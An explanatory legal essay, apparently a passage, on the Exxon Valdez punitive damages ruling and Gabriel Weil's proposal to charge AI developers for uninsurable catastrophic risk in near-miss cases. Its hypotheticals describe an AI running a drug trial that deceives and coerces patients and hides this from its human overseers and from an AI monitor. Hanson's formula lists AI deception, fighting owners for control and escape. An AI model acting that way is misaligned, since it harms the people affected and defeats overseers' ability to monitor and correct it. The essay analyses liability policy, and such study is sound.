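# Exxon Shipping v. Baker and punitive damages for catastrophic AI risk

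## The Exxon Valdez case and the 1:1 limit on punitive damages

In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court cut the punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, an amount equal to the compensation for people whose livelihoods the spill had damaged. The case matters for artificial intelligence because law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that courts award punitive damages against AI developers when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Those awards would have to be many times larger than the harm done, so a general rule limiting punitive damages to the amount of compensation would defeat the proposal.

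Compensatory damages cover a plaintiff's loss, such as a season's fishing income. Courts add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. Lawyers express the two as a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, so $30 of punishment for $10 of loss is 3:1. Ordinary carelessness is not usually enough for punitive damages. In the Exxon case the plaintiffs had to show recklessness, which means disregarding a high risk of harm that the actor knew of or had reason to know of. The Court took this definition from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a standard summary of American injury law. It covers someone who sees the danger and goes ahead anyway, as well as someone who knows the facts but fails to see a danger that a reasonable person would have seen. Unlike malice, recklessness does not require wanting anyone to be hurt.

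Most American injury law is state law, which the Supreme Court cannot rewrite. When the Court reviews a punitive award made under state law, it can decide only whether the award exceeds the constitutional limit. But the Constitution gives federal courts jurisdiction over cases arising at sea, and much of the law in those cases is maritime common law. Federal judges make these rules, which the Supreme Court can change and Congress can override. The justices in *Exxon* could therefore consider what size of punitive award would make good law.

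### The spill and the trial

The Exxon Valdez, a tanker more than 900 feet long, left the Alaskan port of Valdez on the evening of March 23, 1989, carrying 53 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon supervisors knew that its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had completed a 28-day alcohol treatment program while working for the company. He then dropped out of the follow-up program and resumed drinking. The jury later heard testimony, which Exxon contested, that managers knew of the relapse and that company officials drank with him. Witnesses said he drank at least five double vodkas in Valdez bars before sailing.

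Hazelwood took the ship across the inbound shipping lane to avoid ice. This was a standard move, but it pointed the tanker at a reef, so the ship had to turn back. Hazelwood put the ship on autopilot, which sped it up, and left the bridge two minutes before the turn. He said he left to do paperwork. The third mate, who was not licensed to navigate those waters, failed to make the turn. The tanker struck Bligh Reef just after midnight and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound.

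Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on cleanup. It also paid $125 million in criminal fines and restitution, at least $900 million to the United States and Alaska for damage to natural resources, and $303 million in voluntary settlements with private parties. In the remaining suit, over economic losses, more than 32,000 fishermen, Alaska Natives and landowners sought punitive damages. In a 2001 opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alaska, Judge Kleinfeld stressed that it was "a case about commercial fishing." The jury was instructed to award nothing for harm to the environment because the settlement with the two governments had already covered it.

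Exxon admitted negligence, so the trial was about recklessness and the amount of damages. The judge instructed the jury that a corporation is responsible for the reckless acts of its managerial employees on the job, and the jury found both Hazelwood and Exxon reckless. In September 1994 it awarded punitive damages of $5,000 against Hazelwood and $5 billion against Exxon.

The trial judge put the relevant compensatory damages at $507.5 million, so the ratio of the jury's punitive award to compensatory damages was about 9.9:1. The Ninth Circuit sent the award back to him twice because the Supreme Court had issued new rulings on the constitutional limit. When the case reached the Ninth Circuit a third time, the award was still $4.5 billion, or 8.9:1, and the court cut it to $2.5 billion, or 4.9:1. The Supreme Court then lowered the ratio to 1:1.

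All these ratios depend on what one counts as compensation. The jury awarded the commercial fishermen $287 million in compensatory damages, and the ratio of the $5 billion punitive award to that amount is about 17:1. The environmental law scholar William Rodgers argued that even the larger total was far too small. In *Punitive Decisionmaking*, Rodgers (2009) estimated that Exxon underpaid for economic and environmental damage by roughly $10 billion, and argued that a ratio makes sense only if "compensatory" means the damage done, rather than the fraction of it that the company had to pay for. One can accept this argument while doubting his figure, because a limit based on compensation omits any damage that the compensation omits.

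### How the justices voted

Eight justices decided the case because Samuel Alito took no part. They split 4 to 4 on whether maritime law makes a shipowner liable in punitive damages for the recklessness of its managers. The tie left Exxon liable under the lower court's ruling but set no precedent, so the question remained open for later maritime cases. All eight agreed that the federal Clean Water Act did not rule out punitive damages for the plaintiffs' economic losses.

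The justices split 5 to 3 on the size of the award. David Souter wrote the opinion, which John Roberts, Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas joined. John Paul Stevens, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer would have let the $2.5 billion award stand.

### Souter's argument for a ratio

Souter began by rejecting the most common complaint about punitive damages, finding that juries had not "mass-produced runaway awards." By most accounts, the typical punitive award was smaller than the compensatory one, and the share of winning plaintiffs who got punitive damages from juries in large counties had, if anything, fallen from 6.1% in 1992 to 5.6% in 2001.

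Souter was troubled that nobody could predict the size of a punitive award. His main evidence came from *Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006), which used trial results collected directly from the court clerks of 46 large counties. In jury trials with punitive damages, the median ratio was 0.62:1, the mean was 2.90:1 and the standard deviation was 13.81. This pattern arises when most ratios are low and a few are enormous. Ratios varied less when judges sat without juries, with a median of 0.66:1, a mean of 1.60:1 and a standard deviation of 4.54, though Souter thought that spread remarkable too.

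Souter conceded that a wide spread in punitive awards is no fault if the cases themselves differ widely, and might even be desirable if similar cases came out alike. His evidence that they did not was one anecdote about two Alabama suits with strikingly similar facts, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. He added that he knew of no scholarship pointing the other way. Researchers had studied this question by giving the same hypothetical case to many mock juries and comparing the answers, but the Court declined to rely on these experiments because Exxon had paid for some of them. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, for example, thanked Exxon for its financial support in their study of the sources of arbitrariness in punitive awards. Rodgers accused the Court of relying on this research while disowning it. The opinion offers little support for that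 accusation, since its figures come from other studies, but the refusal did leave Souter without systematic evidence on whether juries treat similar cases alike.

Souter then turned from unpredictability to fairness. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, had described a "bad man" who cares about the law only for what it will do to him. Souter argued that even this man should be able to know roughly what he risks by choosing one course of action over another, and that others like him who cause similar damage should face a fair chance of similar punishment. Fisher, who argued the case for the losing plaintiffs, concluded in *The Exxon Valdez Case and Regularizing Punishment* (2009) that the perceived unpredictability of awards troubled the Court more than their size did.

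Souter considered three remedies. The first was better verbal guidance. Maryland's courts review punitive awards against nine listed factors and Alabama's against seven, but he doubted that such lists could restrain outlier awards. He pointed to criminal sentencing, where experienced judges working from general standards had given similar offenders widely different terms until Congress brought in numerical guidelines. The second was a dollar cap, which he rejected because no single figure would suit every injury and because a court, unlike a legislature, cannot index its figure to inflation or choose when to revisit it. He settled on the third, a maximum ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, which adjusts automatically because the jury values the actual loss in current money.

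The Court still had to choose a ratio. A slim majority of the states that used one had chosen 3:1, but their limits also covered malicious defendants and people who took dangerous risks for profit. Souter classed Exxon's conduct as "worse than negligent but less than malicious," and it had earned the company nothing. Federal statutes that triple a plaintiff's damages, in effect a 2:1 ratio, did not fit either. Congress had designed the antitrust version to encourage lawsuits that might otherwise not be brought, but a spill this large was bound to bring suits and prosecutions anyway.

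So Souter turned back to the studies of verdicts, which together put the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages at about 0.65:1 for conduct ranging from gross negligence to malice. He reasoned that awards at or below the median should roughly express what jurors think reasonable for defendants who are not exceptionally blameworthy, and that most of the erratic awards lie above it. He therefore concluded that 1:1, somewhat higher than the median, was "a fair upper limit in such maritime cases." He found some confirmation in the Clean Water Act, which allows criminal fines of up to $25,000 a day for negligent violations and up to $50,000 for knowing ones. Doubling the penalty for worse conduct has the same effect as adding punitive damages equal to compensation.

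### From a median to a ceiling

The last step is the weakest in the opinion. Half the awards fall above the median and half below, as in any list, so the median does not separate reasonable awards from excessive ones. *Shifting Course in Admiralty* (2009), a comment in the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy, makes this objection. Souter's answer is the premise about blame, that the lower half of the list covers ordinary reckless defendants, while the upper half covers malicious or greedy defendants and mistaken awards. He wrote that one "would expect" this of a well-functioning system, but cited no data that sorted awards by degree of fault.

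The premise is also hard to reconcile with his complaint about juries. If ratios rise with blame reliably enough for the lower half to represent the lesser wrongs, then much of the spread reflects real differences between defendants and is not a defect. If ratios are instead as haphazard as he feared, reckless defendants could appear anywhere in the list, and the median for all cases is a poor guide to the right penalty for them.

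Another problem is that Souter set the penalty for one of the worst oil spills in American history using a sample made up mostly of modest local disputes. The study covered 11,610 trials that plaintiffs won, fewer than 5% of which ended in punitive damages. About 60% of those punitive awards were under $100,000. The average compensatory award in these cases was $1.4 million, so the Exxon plaintiffs' $507.5 million was some 370 times larger.

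Eisenberg, Heise and Wells, three of the study's co-authors, objected to his use of it. Their *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) argues that the spread looks alarming only when one ignores the compensatory award, the variable that best explains punitive awards. An earlier abstract of the paper, reprinted in *Law Profs Contend Their Statistical Studies Were Misused* (2009), a notice from the California law firm Horvitz & Levy, describes what they found when they grouped the cases by the size of the compensatory award. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was reasonably stable where compensation was high and significantly more variable, for explicable reasons, where it was low, so pooling the two groups made juries look more erratic than they were.

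This criticism does not wholly favor the plaintiffs. According to the same abstract, the cut may have brought Exxon's award into line with other cases of high compensation. The objection is to applying the 1:1 limit at every level of compensation, including the low end, where the study found the most variation and where a modest AI accident would probably fall.

Hersch and Viscusi (2010), in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, similarly concluded that 1:1 as a fair upper bound "lacks a sound scientific basis." They had earlier disagreed with Eisenberg's group over whether juries are harsher than judges, and Viscusi had co-authored some of the mock-jury research that the Court set aside. Since both sides of a long-running empirical dispute reject the Court's inference, little statistical case for it remains. The 1:1 limit is better understood as a policy choice, which the Court had the power to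 make in maritime cases.

### The dissents

Stevens thought Congress should decide whether to limit punitive damages. He accepted that the Court had the power to make the rule, but pointed out that federal statutes now dominate maritime injury law and that Congress had passed several on shipowners' liability without limiting punitive damages in cases like this one. An 1851 law shields shipowners from large liabilities for wrongs committed without their knowledge, but Exxon had not tried to invoke it. The 1973 statute on the trans-Alaska pipeline made shippers of its oil liable without proof of fault and capped that liability, but did not limit punitive damages. Stevens added that the majority had not found any state court that had imposed a precise ratio on its own authority, since the states with ratios had got them from their legislatures.

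Souter replied that judges had made most of this law, including the fishermen's right to sue for purely economic loss, and that Congress's silence did not relieve them of responsibility for its defects. He added that judges had set numbers before, such as the 21-year period in the old rule limiting how long a will can tie up property, and that Congress could change the 1:1 limit if it disliked it. This is a sound defense of the Court's power to set the limit, but Stevens had already conceded that power. *Shifting Course in Admiralty* denies it, arguing that federal judges must base even maritime rules on a statute or on prevailing state law, and that state ratios, which ranged from 1:1 to 5:1, showed no consensus to borrow.

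Stevens's second objection was that if the problem was a few outlying awards, appellate judges could already strike those down as abuses of discretion and leave the rest alone. Souter answered that Stevens himself would have upheld $2.5 billion, about five times what the majority considered reasonable, so this kind of review could hardly be trusted to catch outliers. Souter's answer is circular, because Stevens's willingness to uphold the award counts against appellate review only for someone who already accepts that a ratio of about 1:1 is right.

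He also argued that maritime law provides less compensation than the law on land, and often none for purely emotional or purely economic harm, so punitive damages in maritime cases may partly serve to compensate victims. The majority had a stronger answer to this argument. The jury had been instructed to use punitive damages only to punish and deter, and a recovery of half a billion dollars did not look inadequate. Ginsburg called the question close, agreed with Stevens that it should be left to Congress, and asked, among other things, whether a greater risk should raise the ratio.

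Breyer agreed with the majority that punitive damages need standards that give fair notice, but he objected to applying the limit rigidly. He noted that even the Court's constitutional rulings had allowed for exceptions to their numerical limits, and he would have made one for Exxon. The jury could reasonably have believed that the company knowingly let a relapsed alcoholic repeatedly take a loaded supertanker through waters that thousands of people depended on for a living. Given that conduct, Breyer wrote, a disaster "was only a matter of time." The trial judge had reviewed the $5 billion award three times and found it justified by the facts each time, and the appeals court had since halved it.

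Souter, writing for the majority, responded by treating the case "categorically as one of recklessness," because the jury had found recklessness and nobody had asked it to consider anything worse. He added that he did not mean to call the conduct less than reprehensible. But the definition of recklessness he had adopted covers everyone from the person who never notices an obvious danger to the person who notices it and carries on. Breyer described Exxon as the latter, but the 1:1 limit applies to both.

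## Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI developers pay for catastrophes they risked

The Exxon Valdez spill cost Exxon roughly $3.4 billion in cleanup, fines and settlements before any punitive damages, and the company stayed in business. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro University Law Center, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for any company to compensate. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a very unlikely event can account for most of the total if it would kill enough people.

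Liability normally deters accidents because a company that must pay for the injuries it causes will spend money to prevent them, up to the point where prevention costs more than the injuries would. This stops working when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether its system does $100 billion or $100 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue it after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

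In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an April 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Weil imagined a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Filan mentioned that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, eight billion deaths are a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of them is an expected loss of $80 billion. That exceeds the developer's expected gain of $50 billion, so the gamble is bad for the world, but it is excellent for the developer because the developer can lose only what it has.

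In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any court to enforce an award for it in practice. He wants developers to pay for these risks in "near miss" cases, where a system causes a harm small enough to compensate but in a way that could have led to an uninsurable one. The court would add the expected harm of the catastrophe to the damages.

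### Charging more for harms that escape the courts

The proposal builds on an older idea in the economics of law. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose H is the harm and P is the probability that a court holds the injurer liable. The injurer should pay H/P when held liable, so that on average it pays P × H/P, which equals H.

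Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, calculates that a defendant who escapes liability half the time should pay twice the harm when caught, and one who escapes 99 times in 100 should pay a hundred times the harm. Those totals include compensation, so the ratios of punitive to compensatory damages are 1:1 and 99:1. Craswell, in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this way of setting damages the multiplier principle.

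On this theory an award can easily be too large. Calandrillo imagines an oil product that costs $20 to make and a spill that does $100 of harm. The shipper can choose among three kinds of tanker:

| Tanker | Cost of the precaution | Chance of a spill | Total cost if the shipper pays $100 per spill | Total cost if it pays $1,100 per spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hull | $0 | 10% | $30 | $130 |
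| Double hull | $4 | 3% | $27 | $57 |
| Triple hull | $10 | 2% | $32 | $52 |

If the shipper pays exactly for the harm it causes, it picks the double hull, which is also the cheapest choice for society. If a court adds punitive damages of $1,000, the shipper picks the triple hull and has to charge at least $52 for shipping that could have cost society $27 in total. Customers willing to pay $27 but not $52 go without. Calandrillo concludes that punitive damages should make up for the harm that goes unpaid and should not depend on how shocking the conduct was, whereas Souter had tied his ratio to blame.

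By this reasoning the Exxon Valdez was a poor candidate for a multiplier. A spill of 11 million gallons was impossible to overlook, and Souter observed that one of that size was bound to bring lawsuits. The *Brief Amici Curiae of Sociologists, Psychologists, and Law and Economics Scholars* (2008), which supported the fishermen, pointed instead to losses that maritime law leaves uncompensated. For example, some salmon permits for Prince William Sound had lost nearly $200,000 in value by the time of the trial. Stevens later raised the problem of uncompensated losses in his dissent. A defendant who owes compensation for only part of the harm pays too little even if every victim sues, and punitive damages can make up the difference.

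The brief, which Calandrillo signed, cited Polinsky and Shavell. McGarity, in *A movement, a lawsuit, and the integrity of sponsored law and economics*, lists both men among the academics whom Exxon contracted after the verdict to study punitive damages. That does not establish that Exxon paid for their 1998 article, and its argument helped both sides. Exxon could say that it had never had a chance of escaping liability, and the fishermen could say that it had escaped some.

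### The drug trial

Dividing by P works only if P is above zero. If a catastrophe kills everyone or closes the courts, nobody collects damages, however large the multiplier is. Weil therefore applies the charge to a different event, one that both the courts and the developer survive.

Weil's main illustration is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system has trouble recruiting patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part instead of reporting the problem. It hides this from its human overseers and from a less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients very ill, and they sue.

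Weil counts this as a near miss because a system that deceives its overseers to fill a drug trial might have deceived them about something worse. It may have exposed itself early only because its goals were narrow or because it did not plan far ahead. The people who deployed it could not have counted on that, because they presumably thought it would not deceive them at all.

Weil gives a numerical example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). An AI system causes 100 patients $100,000 of harm each, so compensatory damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, a 200:1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

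### The formula

A system might injure people in many separate incidents, some more closely related to a possible catastrophe than others. Weil gives a formula for dividing the punitive damages among them in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct.
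- CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that courts can compensate.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to that plaintiff's injury.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Elasticity here measures how much the precautions against the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. The drug trial should score high, since the obvious way to prevent the injuries is to build a system that does not deceive its overseers. A medical chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose because of a misprint in its source material should score low, since correcting the misprint would prevent the injury without reducing the risk of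 catastrophe.

Because CP/CT is a share, a developer that prevents half of its small accidents halves the compensation it owes but still faces punitive damages totaling N. It can reduce those only by reducing the uninsurable risk or by having no small accidents at all, which is one way of gaming the scheme. Dividing the formula by CP gives the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, N/CT × EP/EA. No term in this ratio measures how badly the developer behaved. The ratio is highest for systems that do little everyday harm but carry a large risk of catastrophe.

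Weil is inconsistent about CT. He defines it in terms of expected harm, but later says that estimating it comes down to how much compensable harm the system has actually done. Suppose the drug-trial system had only a one-in-four chance of causing its $10 million accident, and would otherwise have harmed nobody. If CT is the actual harm, the punitive award is $2 billion, but the developer faces it only a quarter of the time and so expects to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk. If CT is the expected harm, $2.5 million, the award is $8 billion and the average payment is the full $2 billion. Using expected harm is equivalent to Polinsky and Shavell's division by P, with P now the chance of a near miss. Only expected harm achieves Weil's stated aim that developers should expect to pay for all the harm they expect to cause. It also raises the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in his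 example from 200:1 to 800:1.

N is much harder to estimate than CT. Weil suggests testing the system for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, evaluators would estimate the probability that the system is capable of taking it and the probability that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from the tested routes gives only a minimum for N, because evaluators will not have thought of every route. Weil would also have them check for more general warning signs, such as resistance to being shut down.

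The jury would estimate the risk as it should have looked to a reasonable person in the developer's position, given what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. In a passage from the paper quoted in his post, Weil says the accident may help evaluators choose which routes to examine but should not change their estimates of the probabilities. He was less strict in the interview, saying a jury could "update on the fact that it failed in this particular way," though not too much. The two statements are consistent if the accident serves only as evidence of what the developer should have known. Jurors may find that distinction hard to keep after weeks of hearing how a machine tricked sick people.

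### How large the awards could be

Weil's 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion harm is modest by the standards of the risks he is worried about. In the AXRP interview he used different odds, again only as an illustration: a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of human extinction. At Filan's $10 million a life, they give the following:

| Catastrophe | Probability | Harm | Expected harm |
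|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| Extinction (8 billion deaths) | 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |

Now suppose the system in the drug trial carried these risks and its victims' compensation came to $50 million, a figure assumed for illustration and not taken from Weil. If that one lawsuit had to cover the whole $81 billion, the ratio would be 1,620:1. If the developer could have expected ten such cases, each with $50 million in compensation and the same elasticity, each would cover $8.1 billion and the ratio would be 162:1. A case with twice the average elasticity would have a ratio of 324:1.

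These figures could easily be too high or too low. Weil pointed out that courts tend to value a life at less than regulators do, because courts do not count its worth to the person who lost it. On the other hand, the $80 billion leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The probability of extinction matters most, because the extinction risk accounts for nearly 99% of the total. If the jury settled on one in ten million instead of one in a million, the total would fall from $81 billion to $9 billion, and the single-case ratio would fall to 180:1. Nobody can check a probability that small against a record of past extinctions, so the jury would have to choose between the parties' experts.

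### What counts as uninsurable

Someone also has to decide which harms are large enough to include in N. Weil told Filan that insurance policies then covered at most around $10 billion, whereas his paper had set the threshold at $1 trillion. An accident that killed 10,000 people would fall between the two, costing $100 billion at $10 million a life. With a $10 billion threshold, the risk of such an accident would add to the punitive damages in near-miss cases. With a $1 trillion threshold, courts would leave it to compensatory damages, even though no insurer would cover the full amount.

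Weil would start with a low threshold and let developers argue for a higher one. A developer that showed it could buy a $100 billion policy would face punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion. This seems sensible because it puts the burden of proof on the party that can most easily find out how much coverage is available, and it gives developers a reason to look for more.

The same limit applies to the awards, since an $81 billion award is about eight times the largest policy Weil described, and a developer without a fortune of its own could not pay it. For a system with a 1% chance of causing extinction, the expected harm at $10 million a life is $800 trillion, which no company could pay. Near-miss awards can therefore make a developer bear the full cost of a catastrophe only when the catastrophe is very unlikely. Once N exceeds what the developer can pay, additional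 risk costs it nothing, which is the problem Weil set out to solve.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil pairs the awards with two other changes. The first is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already applies this rule to a few activities, and *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Without strict liability, many near misses would produce no award. The developer in the drug trial, for example, may have taken every precaution known at the time, and a court applying the ordinary negligence rule would then find in its favor. The second change, made for the same reason, is to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

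He also thinks that strict liability would lead to more safety research. A company liable only for negligence does not have to do more than follow established practice. This matters in AI because, as Weil notes, nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. He answers the objection that strict liability would slow innovation by arguing that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That holds if juries estimate the risks about right. If they badly overestimate them, developers will spend too much on precautions, like Calandrillo's shipper, who pays for a third hull that is not worth its cost.

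The other change is compulsory liability insurance, with more coverage required for systems with more dangerous capabilities. Filan had objected that liability will not restrain executives who think the risk is imaginary, and Weil agreed that liability alone would not. An insurer does not share the company's enthusiasm for its product and loses money if it underestimates the risk. A developer could not deploy the system unless it persuaded an insurer to write an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough capital to do without one.

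Compulsory insurance would also make it harder to hand dangerous work to a company with few assets. Calandrillo blames large punitive awards for encouraging oil companies to hire thinly funded contractors. He cites the *Prestige*, an old single-hulled tanker with a Liberian owner, a Greek manager and a Russian charterer, which sank off Spain in 2002 and cost more than $2 billion to clean up. An AI developer could similarly leave deployment to a small firm. Weil answers that victims could often sue every company in the chain that was liable through its own conduct, and in most states they could collect the full amount from any one of them. If only the small firm was liable, however, insurance would be the victims' main protection.

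Weil has kept to this combination. A Harvard College (2026) notice for his talk that February lists strict liability, insurance that scales with capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, its values change without its owners noticing, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than many others, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. He reasoned that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, in which a system tried to hide its plans or break free and failed. If owners had to pay more the closer the miss, they would also work to prevent the disaster. He too called for strict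 liability and compulsory insurance. His formula for the damages is:

D = (M + H) × F^k

D is the total owed and H is the harm to the victims. Policymakers would choose M, a positive sum of money, and F, a number greater than 1. The exponent k (Hanson writes N) is the number of conditions, out of eight, that helped cause the harm. Seven are about the system: it was improving itself, acting as an agent, working across a wide range of tasks, deceiving people intentionally, changing greatly in its values, fighting its owners for control of itself, or stealing from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently. Because M is positive, the owner of a system that came close to escaping would owe a large sum even if the system had hurt almost nobody.

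Weil discussed the idea with Hanson, who wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told Filan that he found the formula fairly arbitrary. He saw no good reason to weight all the conditions equally, and many of them are matters of degree, so juries would still use a good deal of discretion.

The drug trial supports his point. Suppose that three of the conditions clearly apply and the parties dispute a fourth, whether the owners monitored the system negligently. To produce damages of about $81 billion from $50 million of harm, F would have to be about 12 (ignoring M). The developer would then owe $86 billion if three conditions apply and just over $1 trillion if four do. Weil's own formula is nearly as sensitive to the probability of extinction, but a jury using it would at least be arguing about the size of the risk, which the award is meant to reflect.

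Filan asked whether it might be worth giving up some accuracy for a simpler formula that people could apply predictably. Weil said that such a formula would be very useful and that a legislature could write one into a statute, but he did not think anyone yet knew how to design it. He was not very worried about unpredictable juries in the meantime. He argued that deterrence depends on the award a developer expects when it decides whether to deploy a system, so juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they do not lean consistently one way. Souter, by contrast, thought in *Exxon* that typical awards were reasonable and objected to how widely awards varied.

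Weil's argument also assumes that developers can pay the awards that come out too high. Suppose the right award is $81 billion, the developer can pay exactly that, and juries are equally likely to award $41 billion or $121 billion. The average award is right, but the developer pays either $41 billion or $81 billion, an average of $61 billion. When awards are close to the most a company can pay, even unbiased errors make it pay too little on average.

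## Whether the ruling and the constitutional limits would block such awards

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the 1:1 limit in *Exxon* as a rule of maritime common law, but the patients in Weil's drug trial would sue under state tort law. A state court can therefore disregard the limit unless maritime law applies, for example because the AI was steering a ship.

States, including their legislatures, must respect the due process limit on punitive damages. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court reads it as a ban on "grossly excessive" punitive awards.

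### How close the constitutional limit comes to 1:1

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that owed $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards well beyond "a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that where compensation is substantial, 1:1 might be the most the Constitution allows. Utah's highest court then cut the award to about $9 million, a ratio of about 9:1.

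In footnote 28 of *Exxon*, Souter returned to the 1:1 remark. Punitive damages can give people a reason to sue over losses too small to justify a lawsuit, but plaintiffs who could sue together for $500 million needed no such incentive. In that case, he wrote, "the constitutional outer limit may well be 1:1." The drug-trial patients have lost $100,000 each and could also sue as a group. If a court followed the footnote, it might allow them $10 million in punitive damages, compared with the $2 billion Weil proposes.

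But the footnote is weak authority. The Court had already decided the case under maritime law and did not need to say what the constitutional limit was. Ginsburg asked whether the justices would next hold that 1:1 is the ceiling in every state, and the majority did not answer. Scalia and Thomas, whose votes Souter needed, joined his opinion but repeated their view that the constitutional limits were a mistake.

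Outside maritime law, courts have since applied *Exxon*'s 1:1 ratio of punitive damages to compensation selectively. In *Roby v. McKesson* (2009), California's Supreme Court cut a $15 million punitive award to $1.9 million, equal to the compensation, because it did not find the employer's conduct especially reprehensible. Missouri's courts have allowed much higher ratios. In *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020), the Missouri Court of Appeals approved about $1.6 billion in punitive damages for women who blamed talcum powder for their ovarian cancer. Their compensation was $500 million, almost the same as in *Exxon*. In May 2025 it upheld $611 million against Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, after the trial judge cut the punitive part to nine times the compensation.

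The Institute for Legal Reform (2023), a business lobby that campaigns against large awards, said that courts often reduce them but complained that "many outsized awards survive." That fits the Missouri cases, though the lobby has reason to stress the awards that survived.

The best-known recent verdict over automated driving also had a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The ratio is about 4.7:1 counting only Tesla's share of the losses and 1.6:1 counting all of them. The verdict shows that a jury can punish a technology company heavily at a ratio far below 200:1,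 though it does not settle what the Constitution allows.

So a 1:1 ratio is not the general rule outside maritime law, but courts take the single-digit limit seriously. At a 9:1 ratio, the patients could receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what Weil's calculation requires.

### The three tests in *BMW v. Gore*

The ratio is one of three tests that courts use to decide whether an award is grossly excessive. The U.S. Supreme Court set out these tests in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore had bought a BMW as new without knowing that the company had repainted it. His loss was $4,000, and Alabama's courts gave him $2 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 500:1. The Court held that a defendant must have fair notice of how severe the penalty could be. To judge this, courts look at how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the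 "harm or potential harm" to the plaintiff, and how the award compares with civil penalties for similar conduct.

The Court called reprehensibility perhaps the most important of these guideposts. The drug-trial developer's conduct looks worse than BMW's in one respect, because the drug made people very ill, while BMW's paint job endangered nobody. The Court also treats deceit as worse than negligence, but in the drug trial the AI system deceived people, including its own developer. Weil's formula ignores blame, and it is hard to see how a $2 billion punishment for a blameless company could pass a test that starts with blame.

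Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that existing law already exposes reckless developers to punitive damages. If a developer defended the release of a dangerous model by saying that it had been unable to reduce the danger, he writes, it "would invite a punitive damages award." Weil's proposal is much easier to defend in such a case, although the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would still be a problem.

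The comparison with civil penalties also weighs against such awards. In *Gore*, the punitive award was 1,000 times the $2,000 fine Alabama could have imposed. The nearest equivalents for AI are the fines under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. A $2 billion award would be 2,000 times either maximum.

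The patients could reply that these fines mainly punish failures to publish safety plans, follow them or report incidents, so they are a poor guide to what a company should pay for making people ill while risking a catastrophe. That distinction is fair, but the patients would still have no larger penalty to cite as a warning to the company that it could owe billions.

### Which exceptions fit an AI developer

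Souter limited the 1:1 ratio to cases like Exxon's, which he described as "reckless action, profitless to the tortfeasor." He recognized that courts had allowed higher ratios when a defendant acted for profit, when the wrong was hard to detect, or when the loss was too small to be worth a lawsuit.

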